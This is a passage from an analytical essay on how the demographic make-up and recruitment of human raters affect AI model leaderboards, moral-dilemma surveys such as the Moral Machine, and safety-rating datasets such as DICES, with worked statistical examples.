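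Prolific's account of the first release, which had 27 models and 11% fewer comparisons, is also more cautious. Prolific said the differences between groups were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings" and that Gemini led in nearly all groups. Either the reversal appeared only with the extra data, or Prolific didn't consider a different winner in one group a fundamental change. The dataset is public, so other researchers could settle this by calculating the probability that each model was best among young Americans.

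Participants chose their own conversation topics and the ranking model does not adjust for them, so topics may explain some of the age effect, as they may for PRISM's regional shifts. Prolific lists the link between topics and demographic differences as future work.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the result. Prolific's *Validate your AI models with real-world testing* advertises access to more than 200,000 people, with over 300 filters for selecting them. A finding that demographics matter helps sell that service. This interest makes the missing noise baseline more regrettable, but it is no reason to dismiss the study, particularly as the researchers released their data.

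### Other leaderboards and other populations

Prolific's *Product Updates* describes a newer version of the same leaderboard, with nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads. Age is still the largest source of disagreement, but the top models are highly consistent across groups. A reversal at the top is therefore less likely in the newer ranking, but it can't be ruled out because the update doesn't include ranks by age.

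Age seemed to matter little in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which ranks models on marketing ideas. Models kept much the same order across the age groups from 25 to 64. The order shifted more in the groups aged 18 to 24 and 65 to 74, with GPT-4o first in both. These groups had only 192 and 97 evaluations, which may explain the shifts. The benchmark suggests that the age effect depends on the task. It doesn't contradict HUMAINE, because people may agree more about marketing copy than about conversation.

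Even a real age effect changes the overall winner only if the sample contains enough young people. Suppose, for illustration, that people under 35 preferred Magistral to Gemini by 52% to 48%, and everyone else preferred Gemini by 55% to 45%. According to the threshold formula, Magistral would win only if more than

$$w^{*}=\frac{50-45}{52-45}=71\%$$

of participants were under 35. If young people preferred it by 55% to 45%, the threshold would fall to 50%.

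Some leaderboards have mostly young participants. SEAL Showdown, which the data-labelling company Scale AI launched in September 2025, collects votes from users of its own chat service. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that 58.2% of users are aged 18 to 34 and 7.4% are 55 or over. With that mix, Magistral would come top in the second version of the example but not in the first.

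SEAL Showdown ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first, a different winner from HUMAINE's, but age isn't necessarily the reason. The two leaderboards compared different sets of models, and Scale AI adjusted its scores for the length, formatting and loading time of answers. Those adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first on the same votes. HUMAINE makes no such adjustments, so its age differences could partly reflect how much people of different ages like long or heavily formatted answers. Scale AI also announced separate rankings by country, education, age and language, which could provide an independent check on HUMAINE. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) notes that SEAL Showdown's participants are unpaid volunteers.

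An organiser also has to decide which population the ranking is for. HUMAINE's weights describe the general public, including people who rarely use chatbots. Weights based on chatbot users would probably give young people more influence and so improve Magistral's chances. Neither choice is a statistical error, but an organiser should choose before seeing which model wins.

A ranking need not produce a single winner, either. The robust variant of the lottery that Khalaf and colleagues propose protects the worst-served group. It is sure to choose one model alone if that model at least ties with every rival in every group and clearly beats each of them in some group. Gemini would not meet this condition if young Americans really preferred Magistral, and the method might then recommend a mixture of the two.

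### Preferences within and between five countries

HUMAINE covers two English-speaking countries and only the answers that existing models gave. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a survey with more countries and a deliberately wider range of answers. A team based mainly at Meta commissioned YouGov to survey 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race.

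Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel ideas or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers for each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. The researchers selected the other three to represent opposite ends of a value scale and a balanced position between them. Most requests used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

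The five countries had very similar distributions of preferences on these scales, though individuals within each country varied widely. The researchers suspect this similarity arose because the requests were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion. If so, national differences on such surveys may be a poor guide to which chatbot answers people in each country will choose.

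Both parts of this finding need qualification. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, so the similarity between countries applies only to choices among the other three answers. The countries differed greatly in how often participants chose the default, with rates of 61% for Americans, 53% for Italians, 51% for the French, 45% for Brazilians and 35% for Indians.

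If a developer had decided to keep the default answers only if they won more than half of all choices, the US and Italian samples would have led it to keep them, and the Brazilian and Indian samples would have led it to reject them. The French result was too close to call. When each country is weighted equally, the default answers win 49% of choices. Excluding India raises this to 52.5%, and excluding the US lowers it to 46%. The choice of countries could therefore reverse the decision, even though the countries looked alike on the value scales. Translation may explain part of the difference between countries, since Americans read the original English text while most others read translations.

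The variation within countries is probably overstated. If the requests were split evenly between the two scales, each participant saw about seven per scale. After the default answers are removed, an average American's score on each scale is based on fewer than three choices. Someone choosing at random would often score well to one side of the centre, so much of the apparent variation could arise even if everyone had similar tastes.

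### How similar answers hide disagreement

Groups with different values can rate answers alike when all the answers express the same values, as PRISM's often did. To test how common this is, the researchers generated sets of four answers to their everyday requests with 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which values each answer expressed. On average, 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values and 30% contained one expressing survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that reflected diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

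The effect on a comparison between groups could be large. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another would choose a traditional answer whenever they could. If only 15% of sets contained one, the groups would choose traditional answers 10.5% and 4.5% of the time, a difference of 6 points instead of 40. If 60% of sets contained one, the difference would be 24 points.

Training results fit this explanation. The researchers had a GPT-4o judge consistently pick the more traditional of PRISM's original answers, then trained a small Llama model on those choices with DPO. The trained model's answers were more traditional than the untrained model's in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When they used the more varied answers instead, the figure was 81%. The judge applied the same standard throughout, so disagreement among raters can't explain the weaker result with PRISM's answers.

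HUMAINE may have the same problem, so its small shifts for ethnicity and politics are good evidence about how the groups would choose among those 28 models, but weaker evidence about what they would want from a model built to suit them.

The researchers used the more varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. A data-labelling company hired the 3,603 participants, who were not part of the YouGov survey. All needed some English because the instructions were in English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on the same material, which is rarely possible with PRISM.

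Older people were hard to recruit. Many participants over 55 needed live help by video call to use the software, and this age group made up 12% of the American sample and 4% of the Indian one. The researchers also selected a more balanced subset of 2,215 people, but its age targets reflect users of generative AI rather than all adults. People aged 55 and over make up 18% of the subset's American participants, so a ranking based on it would give fairly little weight to the age group that liked Magistral least in HUMAINE.

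## Volunteer pools compared with representative samples

HUMAINE and Community Alignment paid their participants, so the organisers could reserve places for older people or for a particular ethnic group. An open website attracts whoever happens to hear about it. That can be far more people than any organiser could afford to pay, but the organiser gives up control over who they are.

### Forty million decisions about a failing car

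The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that by December 2017 the site had collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each one, one group dies if the car stays on course and another dies if it swerves. Two dilemmas tested each of six factors: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of characters. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. The software also varied which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave nine preferences to measure.

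For age, the measure is the difference

$$\Delta=P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old})$$

which came to 0.49. One group always survives and the other dies, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the young survived in (1 + 0.49)/2 = 74.5% of choices. A value of zero would mean indifference, and a negative value would be a reversal. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

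About a fifth of visitors to the Moral Machine filled in an optional survey about themselves. About 70% of these respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that many placed themselves in the middle of the political scale. Awad and colleagues suggest that the pool resembles tech-savvy internet users with an interest in AI and self-driving cars, but concede that this is hard to check.

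*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to build an automated system for such dilemmas. To estimate the voters' collective opinion, it drew visitors with equal probability, so a pool that was 70% male would give men 70% of the influence. *SimBench* (2025) uses the website's answers to test how well language models simulate people. It tells the model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website. That description seems right, since the visitors are not a representative sample of any country.

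### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and strongest in the Southern. Southern participants were also less inclined to spare humans over pets, and more inclined to spare women and the physically fit. The clusters hardly differed on sparing pedestrians over passengers or people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

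These differences are mostly in strength. The researchers standardized each preference before forming the clusters, so a small absolute difference could count as much as a large one. In the country plots in their supplement, no country falls below about 0.3 for sparing the young, 0.35 for sparing more lives or 0.2 for sparing humans, so at least 60% of choices in every country favored each of these. The preferences for higher status, fitness and legal crossing are also positive everywhere. Only the preferences for women, pedestrians and staying on course come close to zero in any country.

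The US, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied disproportionately many visitors. Instead of accepting that mix, one could weight countries equally, which would make Luxembourg as influential as China, or weight them by population. Awad and colleagues consider each of the three options defensible and open to criticism. None of these options could reverse the six preferences that are positive in every country, so the mix of countries matters less than one might fear.

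The order of the preferences could change, though. The lowest country values for sparing humans over pets are near 0.3, below the lowest for sparing more lives, so in at least one country the preference for sparing more lives was the stronger of the two. Some of these extremes may be noise, because a country with 101 participants who each played one session has about 200 choices on species, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12.

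### Reweighting the American answers

To check whether the unusual make-up of the pool had distorted the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of American visitors who took the survey. They divided these visitors into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and compared each cell's share of visitors with its share of the population in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each visitor's weight was their cell's census share divided by its visitor share. Twenty cells, representing less than 4% of the population, had no visitors, so the researchers dropped them.

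The weights made little difference. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order and remained nearly the same size. Of the nine preferences, only the second weakest, for pedestrians over passengers, changed direction or rank. In their manuscript, Awad and colleagues had already described this preference and the one for staying on course as too weak to be fully relevant to policy.

This agreement is only limited evidence that the volunteers were representative. None of the six traits in the survey, including politics and religion, divided the visitors into groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, but women did so more strongly. Changing the shares of groups that agree can't reverse a result, so the pool would have passed this test even if it differed from the public in some other way.

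The researchers also compared the answers of visitors who took the survey with the full set of answers, and found the same directions and order. This is some evidence that people willing to answer extra questions don't hold different moral views from those who aren't. But everyone in the comparison had chosen to visit the website.

Countries whose values are close to those of the US in the World Values Survey also tended to resemble it on the Moral Machine, with a correlation of 0.49. The website's responses evidently reflect real differences between countries, but the correlation would be just as high if visitors everywhere were more willing than their compatriots to sacrifice the old.

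### The same dilemmas put to recruited samples

A more direct check is to ask people who didn't seek out the website. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, used Prolific to recruit about 1,500 people each in the US and the UK, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. They recruited only 328 Americans over 58 instead of 467, and excluded 647 people, more than a fifth of the total, for failing attention checks, so their description of the samples as "quasi-representative" is fair.

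Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the questions. In the first, participants had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill, as on the Moral Machine. Their answers followed the same general pattern as those of the Moral Machine's volunteers, which Bigman and Gray call a close match. The questions covered age, sex, status, fitness, legality, number of lives, passengers and swerving, but not pets.

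The recruited samples and the Moral Machine agree more closely on the direction of preferences than on their size. In the recruited samples, 87.7% chose to save women over men, whereas the Moral Machine's country plots imply less than 70% in every country. This gap may not come from differences between the participants, because the questions also differed. Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, so the people in this choice differed only by sex. On the Moral Machine, a visitor might spare the men because they were crossing legally or because the car would have to swerve to hit them.

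The second version added the option of treating both groups equally. Given that option, 97.9% of respondents wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and large majorities also rejected distinctions by age and status. The answer options alone produced this reversal within one recruited sample. The forced choices seem to contradict Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which prohibits distinctions based on personal features, while those made with the equal-treatment option support it.

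Bigman and Gray repeated the second version, without quotas, with 843 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. This time the third option was for the car to decide without considering personal features, in case people had picked "treat equally" only because it didn't mention killing. Again, most people wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. That differs from the first study, though with a margin of error of 3.4 points it isn't a secure majority. Both the wording and the source of participants had changed, so either could explain the shift.

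In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

The Moral Machine offered no explicit option to treat people equally, so its data can't show how many volunteers would have chosen it. A visitor who objected to judging people could have kept the car on course every time. If a tenth of visitors had done this and the rest had no preference about swerving, the measured preference for staying on course would be 0.1, near the top of the range across countries. Few visitors seem to have taken this approach, perhaps because nothing on the screen suggested it.

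The preferences for saving more lives, the young, women, the fit, people of higher status and people crossing legally remained both after the American data were reweighted and when recruited samples faced a forced choice. The preference for humans over pets remained after the reweighting. Once people could ask for equal treatment, it replaced the preferences based on age, sex, fitness and status, and the preference based on legality became uncertain. In this exercise, the answer options affected the results far more than whether participants were volunteers or recruits.

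### What weights can't correct

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting relies on a strong assumption, that the volunteers in each cell resemble everyone else in it.

Suppose that $W_c$ is the population share of cell *c*, $v_c$ is the support for a rule among volunteers in that cell, and $s_c$ is the support among everyone in it. After perfect weighting, the remaining error is

$$\sum_c W_c\,(v_c-s_c)$$

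The weights correct the shares of the cells. They do nothing about a gap between $v_c$ and $s_c$.

In an invented example, half the population is male, and 20% of each sex are technology enthusiasts. Support for a rule is 30 points higher among enthusiasts than among others of the same sex. The volunteer pool is 70% male and 60% enthusiasts.

| Support for the rule (%) | Women | Men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
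| Enthusiasts | 66 | 74 | |
| Everyone else | 36 | 44 | |
| Whole population | 42 | 50 | 46.0 |
| Volunteers, unweighted | 54 | 62 | 59.6 |
| Volunteers, weighted by sex | 54 | 62 | 58.0 |

The volunteer sample overstates support by 13.6 points, and weighting by sex reduces the error by only 1.6 points. The rule passes comfortably among volunteers, with or without the weights, but fails in the population. Weighting by enthusiasm as well would give the right answer here, but the organiser would have to ask volunteers how enthusiastic they are and would need a matching figure for the population, which no census supplies.

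Recruiting more volunteers would not correct the bias from self-selection. The Moral Machine's estimate of the age effect has a standard error of 0.0008, so its sampling error is already negligible. A well-recruited sample of 1,000, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, would be more accurate than millions of volunteers if self-selection shifted the volunteers' answers by much more than 3 points.

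As a rough guide, the same arithmetic suggests that self-selection is a serious worry for the weak preferences in the Moral Machine results and a minor one for the strong preferences. With the shares in the example, the pool misstates support by 0.4 times the gap between enthusiasts and everyone else. In the pool, 74.5% spared the young. For that to be a minority view in the population, the gap would have to exceed 61 points, which is hard to believe. A preference with an effect of 0.1, or 55% support, would fall to an even split with a gap of 12.5 points.

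### Who votes on LMArena

Much less is known about the people who vote on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Petrova and colleagues describe them as self-selected and anonymous. Kirk and colleagues describe the early users as a narrow community reached through Hugging Face, an AI-sharing platform, and say their conversations leaned towards coding and other tasks. The vote data Kirk and colleagues used doesn't include voter demographics.

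Without demographic profiles of LMArena's voters, nobody can tell what share are men or how young they are, or post-stratify the votes as Awad and colleagues did. The language of the prompts is only weak evidence of where voters come from. LMArena's voters may be mostly young, like those of Scale AI's leaderboard, but they use a different website for different reasons.

Petrova and colleagues raise two further objections to the Arena's rankings that are unrelated to who votes. People often vote after a very short exchange, and developers have been able to test models privately before publishing a result. Either could make the Arena's ranking differ from another leaderboard's even if both had the same voters.

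### GPT models and Zephyr in two pools

Kirk and colleagues compared Arena votes with the PRISM ratings. The datasets had 14 models in common, with 35,359 contests between those models on the Arena and 18,758 in PRISM. To stop frequently compared pairs from dominating, the researchers drew 80 contests per pair from each dataset and ranked the models by the same method. They repeated this 1,000 times.

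OpenAI's GPT models scored significantly lower in PRISM than on the Arena, while the open models zephyr-7b and pythia scored higher. PRISM also had fewer ties (20%, compared with 31% on the Arena), although that depends on its 5-point threshold for a tie.

The intervals around these scores are probably too narrow. They run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws, so they are 90% intervals, although Kirk and colleagues label them 95%. The draws also treat contests as independent, although in PRISM one person's ratings of four answers produce six contests. This may not matter for a large difference, but a borderline one could disappear with wider intervals.

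Even if the differences are real, they can't be put down to the participants, because so much else changed:

| | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid £9 an hour, with a profile for each person | Anonymous visitors who chose to vote |
| Subjects | Two thirds of conversations on values or controversies, by instruction | Mostly whatever visitors wanted, with more coding and practical tasks |
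| Answers | Models told to keep to 50 words | No such limit from PRISM's instructions |
| Judgement | Slider scores for up to four answers | A choice between two answers, or a tie |
| Dates | One month in late 2023 | A longer period |

Kirk and colleagues suggest that conversation topics, sample diversity and incentives could explain the difference. The word limit could matter too. Each additional 100 characters in a PRISM response was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher, so the limit would remove the advantage of a model that gains Arena votes by writing at length. The researchers considered using only Arena votes from the month when they collected PRISM, but that left 9,804 contests, which they judged too few.

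Zephyr's rise looks especially likely to be due to the subjects discussed, since within PRISM it did better in conversations about controversies than in unguided ones. Repeating the comparison with only the unguided conversations would bring the subjects closer to the Arena's and still leave more than 50 PRISM contests per pair of models. If the GPT models then ranked higher, the subjects would be the more likely cause of their fall.

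PRISM as a whole isn't a representative sample either, so the comparison is really between two unusual pools, one of which has better records.

### HUMAINE and LMArena

HUMAINE's stratified sample would be better suited to such a comparison. Petrova and colleagues criticise the Arena's voters but don't compare its ranking with HUMAINE's. A proper comparison needs the same model versions and votes from the same months.

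The limited evidence suggests that volunteer pools and representative samples agree on the best model. Gemini 2.5 Pro won in HUMAINE, in the maximal lottery on LMArena votes, and on Scale AI's leaderboard before the company adjusted its scores. Two pools of volunteers and one stratified sample therefore favoured the same model, though they compared it with different sets of rivals. This is a coarse test, because a model with a large lead can win in pools that disagree about how to rank all the others.

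If the Arena and HUMAINE ranked the models below Gemini differently over the same period, conversation topics would again be an obvious possible explanation. Information seeking accounted for 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations and technical assistance for 2.4%. The most common field was health, at 12.9%, followed by sport and technology. HUMAINE's participants also spent a median of about 15 minutes on the task, and an automatic monitor warned them when they made little effort.

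The HUMAINE data could show how much a volunteer pool's age might matter. An analyst could weight its participants to match the ages of Scale AI's leaderboard users instead of the census, and see which models changed rank. Because all the participants used the same interface and instructions, this would isolate the effect of age. It would not measure the effect of volunteering, because the young people in HUMAINE are also paid Prolific workers.

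### A test that would isolate volunteering

Neither Bigman and Gray's replication nor PRISM's comparison with the Arena put identical questions to an open pool and a recruited sample at the same time. Running both groups through one website on the same dates, with the same wording and stored answers from AI models, would remove most of the rival explanations. Pay would still differ unless the organiser also recruited an unpaid group or paid some of the volunteers.

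An even cleaner design would start from a survey panel whose members the organiser had selected at random from the population.

1. Ask every member the questions about AI, and record their age, sex, education, politics, use of chatbots and interest in technology.
2. Some weeks later, send everyone an unpaid, optional invitation to an open website on the same subject.
3. Compare the original answers of those who visit the website with those of the whole panel.
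4. Weight the visitors by the census traits, then also by chatbot use and interest in technology, and see how much of the gap remains after each step.

The visitors and the whole panel would have answered the same questions under the same conditions, so any difference between their answers would come from who chose to visit. Unlike the control groups in Meta's forums, the panel would include people with no interest in taking part. It would still miss anyone who refuses to join survey panels. People who respond to an email may also differ from those who find a website through social media.

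The numbers are manageable. With two separate groups, detecting a 5-point difference near 50% support, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level, takes about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}570$$

people in each. A 3-point difference would take about 4,400. Rankings need more, because every pair of models is a separate question. Ten models make 45 pairs, so about 1,570 votes on each pair would require roughly 71,000 votes per pool, or about 3,500 people casting 20 votes each. Repeated votes from the same person aren't fully independent, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. LMArena already has more than enough voters for its side of such a test, and HUMAINE recruited a larger sample than this for the other.

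## Safety ratings and how much disagreement group membership explains

Safety rating produces a label for each item, so disagreements can't cancel out across items as they can in a model ranking, which pools thousands of votes. Developers show raters a chatbot's reply or a social media post and ask whether it is safe, harmful or offensive. They typically collect three to five ratings per item and keep the majority label. They then treat that label as the correct answer, train chatbots and filters to match it, and may mark other raters wrong for disagreeing. In this section, a reversal means a change in an item's label.

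### Many raters for the same conversations

Five ratings per item are too few to tell whether a disagreement is between groups or between individuals. Researchers at Google and two British universities therefore built DICES, a public dataset with far more ratings per item (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023). All its conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The larger of its two sets has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the US and India. The smaller has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

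Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on subjects such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". This rule magnifies small differences in how readily people say yes. Someone who wrongly said yes to each question 2% of the time would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. With the 24 questions in the larger set, the figure would be 38%.

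The American pool was not representative because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters. Only 25 of the 104 raters were white, so a majority in this pool can differ from a majority of Americans.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among white raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters and 66% of all non-white raters. According to the threshold formula, a pool more than 53% white would have had no majority for "unsafe". The US population is nearly 60% white, so a pool with the same ethnic makeup might well have fallen just short of a majority.

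The evidence for that reversal is weak. With 25 white raters, the margin of error is about 19 points, which is larger than the gap between their result and 50%. Homan and colleagues also picked the conversation as an illustration, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide between Black and white raters in a few of the 350 conversations. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible here, but we can't tell from one example how common such differences are.

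### Sex, ethnicity, age and country

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for groups with a shared outlook across all 350 conversations. They divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Then they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times to see what ratios would arise by chance.

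Neither age nor sex mattered on its own. Among the ethnic groups, only Latino raters had a ratio significantly above 1 (1.14), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Combinations of ethnicity and sex gave stronger results. White men had a ratio of 1.26, which remained significant after the correction. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with a little under twice as often in the whole pool. But there were only nine white men, so this is weak evidence about white American men in general.

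Asian women, also nine people, had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. An analysis by Homan and colleagues may explain this. They combined both sets of conversations, with 252 raters in total, and used a multilevel model, as Saakyan and colleagues later did for PRISM. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men. A single "Asian" category would average these opposite tendencies and could look unremarkable.

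Some of the other combined effects are estimated from very little data. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were an estimated 3.1 times as likely as white raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters. Allowing traits to combine also barely improved the model's fit, raising the share of variation explained by its fixed factors from 28.1% to 29.7%. Most of that 28.1% is probably not due to demographics, since the factors include the phase of data collection, and the last phase used different and more harmful conversations.

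Homan and colleagues found a strong effect of age, but they describe its direction inconsistently. They report in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts and in another that younger raters were stricter. The stricter age group also varied between individual conversations. Raters from Generation X and older were stricter than Generation Z about a conversation on the lynching tree (67% against 55%). *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which fits a separate model to each DICES group's majority labels, gives an example in which a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly and changes the subject. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

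The comparison between countries comes from the 990 conversations. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, found that American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did, and that women's ratings were similar to each other's and significantly different from men's. They measured how far apart two people's answers were, but not who was stricter.

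### How often the majority label changed

In a later analysis, Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters by the values typical of their country and looked for conversations that a majority of only one group would probably consider unsafe. They found 130 among the 990 DICES conversations (13.1%). The group that considered the conversation unsafe was the one containing India in 107 cases and the one containing the US in the other 23.

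Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because many conversations were close. In about a quarter of the 990 conversations, between 15 and 25 of 40 raters chose each side. But chance would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, so the imbalance of 107 to 23 points to a real difference. That difference might reflect answering habits, though. Indians in Meta's 2025 forum were more supportive of almost everything, and in DICES a rater who is more inclined to say yes calls more conversations unsafe.

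Saakyan and colleagues found similar rates, about 10%, in most of the other datasets they examined. With a stricter standard of certainty, the overall rate fell to about 3%.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) provides the comparison with chance that the DICES figures lack. It collected labels for 1,580 English posts from raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the US, with five ratings per country for each post. The majority labels from all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. Pairs of countries disagreed on an average of 21% of posts, ranging from 16% for Australia and Britain to 26% for Singapore and South Africa.

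Most of the reversals come from using so few raters. Two panels of five drawn at random from all the countries disagreed on 19% of posts. Nationality added only 2 points to that on average, and about 7 for the most distant pair of countries. If 60% of a population would call a post hateful, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of reaching the opposite majority.

Choosing raters deliberately can also change labels. *Jury Learning* (2022) presents a system that predicts how individual raters would vote on a comment. Its user specifies a "jury" of raters and gets that jury's predicted verdict. Sixteen moderators each specified a jury, and on average the verdict differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose labels changed, compared with 37% for the rest. However, the votes were predictions, and the standard classifier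 used a different method as well as a different mix of people, so composition may not explain the full 13.6%.

In DICES, expertise changed the safety labels more than demographics did. Google's trust and safety experts disagreed with the majority of the American pool on 34% of the 350 conversations. On 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and on 4% the reverse. An organiser who considered only the raters' ethnicity and sex could miss the bigger decision of whether to ask specialists or the public.

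### How little individual variation the traits explain

Demographic traits are a poor guide to how a person will rate, even though a tenth of items showed reversals. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to calculate how much of the variation in ten rating tasks could be explained by what was known about the raters. For comparison, they did the same for Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election.

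| What people judged | What was known about them | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of behaviour (volunteers, 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Toxicity of tweets (volunteers, 87 countries) | Demographics | 1.7% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Social bias in online posts | Demographics | 3.1% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics and attitudes | 3.6% |
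| Toxicity of tweets (US) | Demographics and attitudes | 4.5% |
| Irony in online posts | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Acceptability of behaviour (mostly US) | Demographics | 9.7% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% |
| Presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 71.9% |

The total variation in the rating tasks includes differences between the texts, since everyone finds some comments more offensive than others. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed those differences by comparing only ratings of the same item. Even then, no single trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES, 2.6% for offensive Reddit comments, or 6.2% for social media posts rated in 21 countries. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more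 often than two from different groups.

Saakyan and colleagues report that demographics and cultural background each explained about 5% on average across eight datasets, but only of the differences in how strict raters are overall. In the larger DICES set, demographics explained 7.4% of those differences and cultural background 7.6%.

In its regression for the Reddit comments, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) estimates that Black raters' offensiveness ratings were about 0.29 points higher than white raters' on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. It finds no significant difference between men and women.

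### A small share can still reverse a majority

Suppose that half the raters belong to group A and half to group B, and that 55% of A and 45% of B call a reply unsafe. Overall the pool is split evenly. If group A makes up a share *w* of the pool, *a* and *b* are the two groups' rates and *p* is the overall rate, group membership explains

$$\frac{w(1-w)(a-b)^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{0.25\times0.10^2}{0.25}=1\%$$

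of the variation between individuals. Knowing a rater's group would hardly help anyone guess that person's answer, because 45% of the people in each group disagree with their own group's majority. But a pool drawn only from A would label the reply unsafe, and a pool drawn only from B would label it safe.

The share of variation explained looks small because it depends on the square of the gap between groups. If two groups are the same size and the ratings split evenly overall, a share of 1.7%, the most that any trait explained in DICES, corresponds to a gap of 13 percentage points, and a share of 6.2% corresponds to 25 points. For the lynching tree, white raters were 30 points below everyone else, yet whether a rater was white explains less than 7% of the variation.

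A gap between two groups reverses a label only if the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%, so the number of reversals depends on how many items have nearly even splits. In the larger DICES set, about a quarter of the conversations had between 37.5% and 62.5% of raters on each side, or roughly 1% of conversations per percentage point. So a 13-point gap would reverse about 13% of labels if one group completely replaced the other. Raising a group's share from 50% to 70% would move overall support by 2.6 points and reverse about 2.6% of labels. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a moderately unbalanced pool changes far fewer labels than a pool drawn from a single group.

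Experiments with language models show the same contrast between individuals and averages. In persona prompting, researchers give a model a rater's age, sex and other traits and ask it to predict that person's rating. Wang and colleagues tried this with nine models and found that individual predictions were about 59% accurate with or without the traits. But when they averaged the predictions for all the raters of an item, adding the traits raised the correlation with the true average from 0.43 to about 0.53. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but preserves a group's tendency. On an evenly split item, one rater's yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 50 points, which would hide a 13-point gap between groups, whereas the average of 40 raters has a standard deviation of 8 points.

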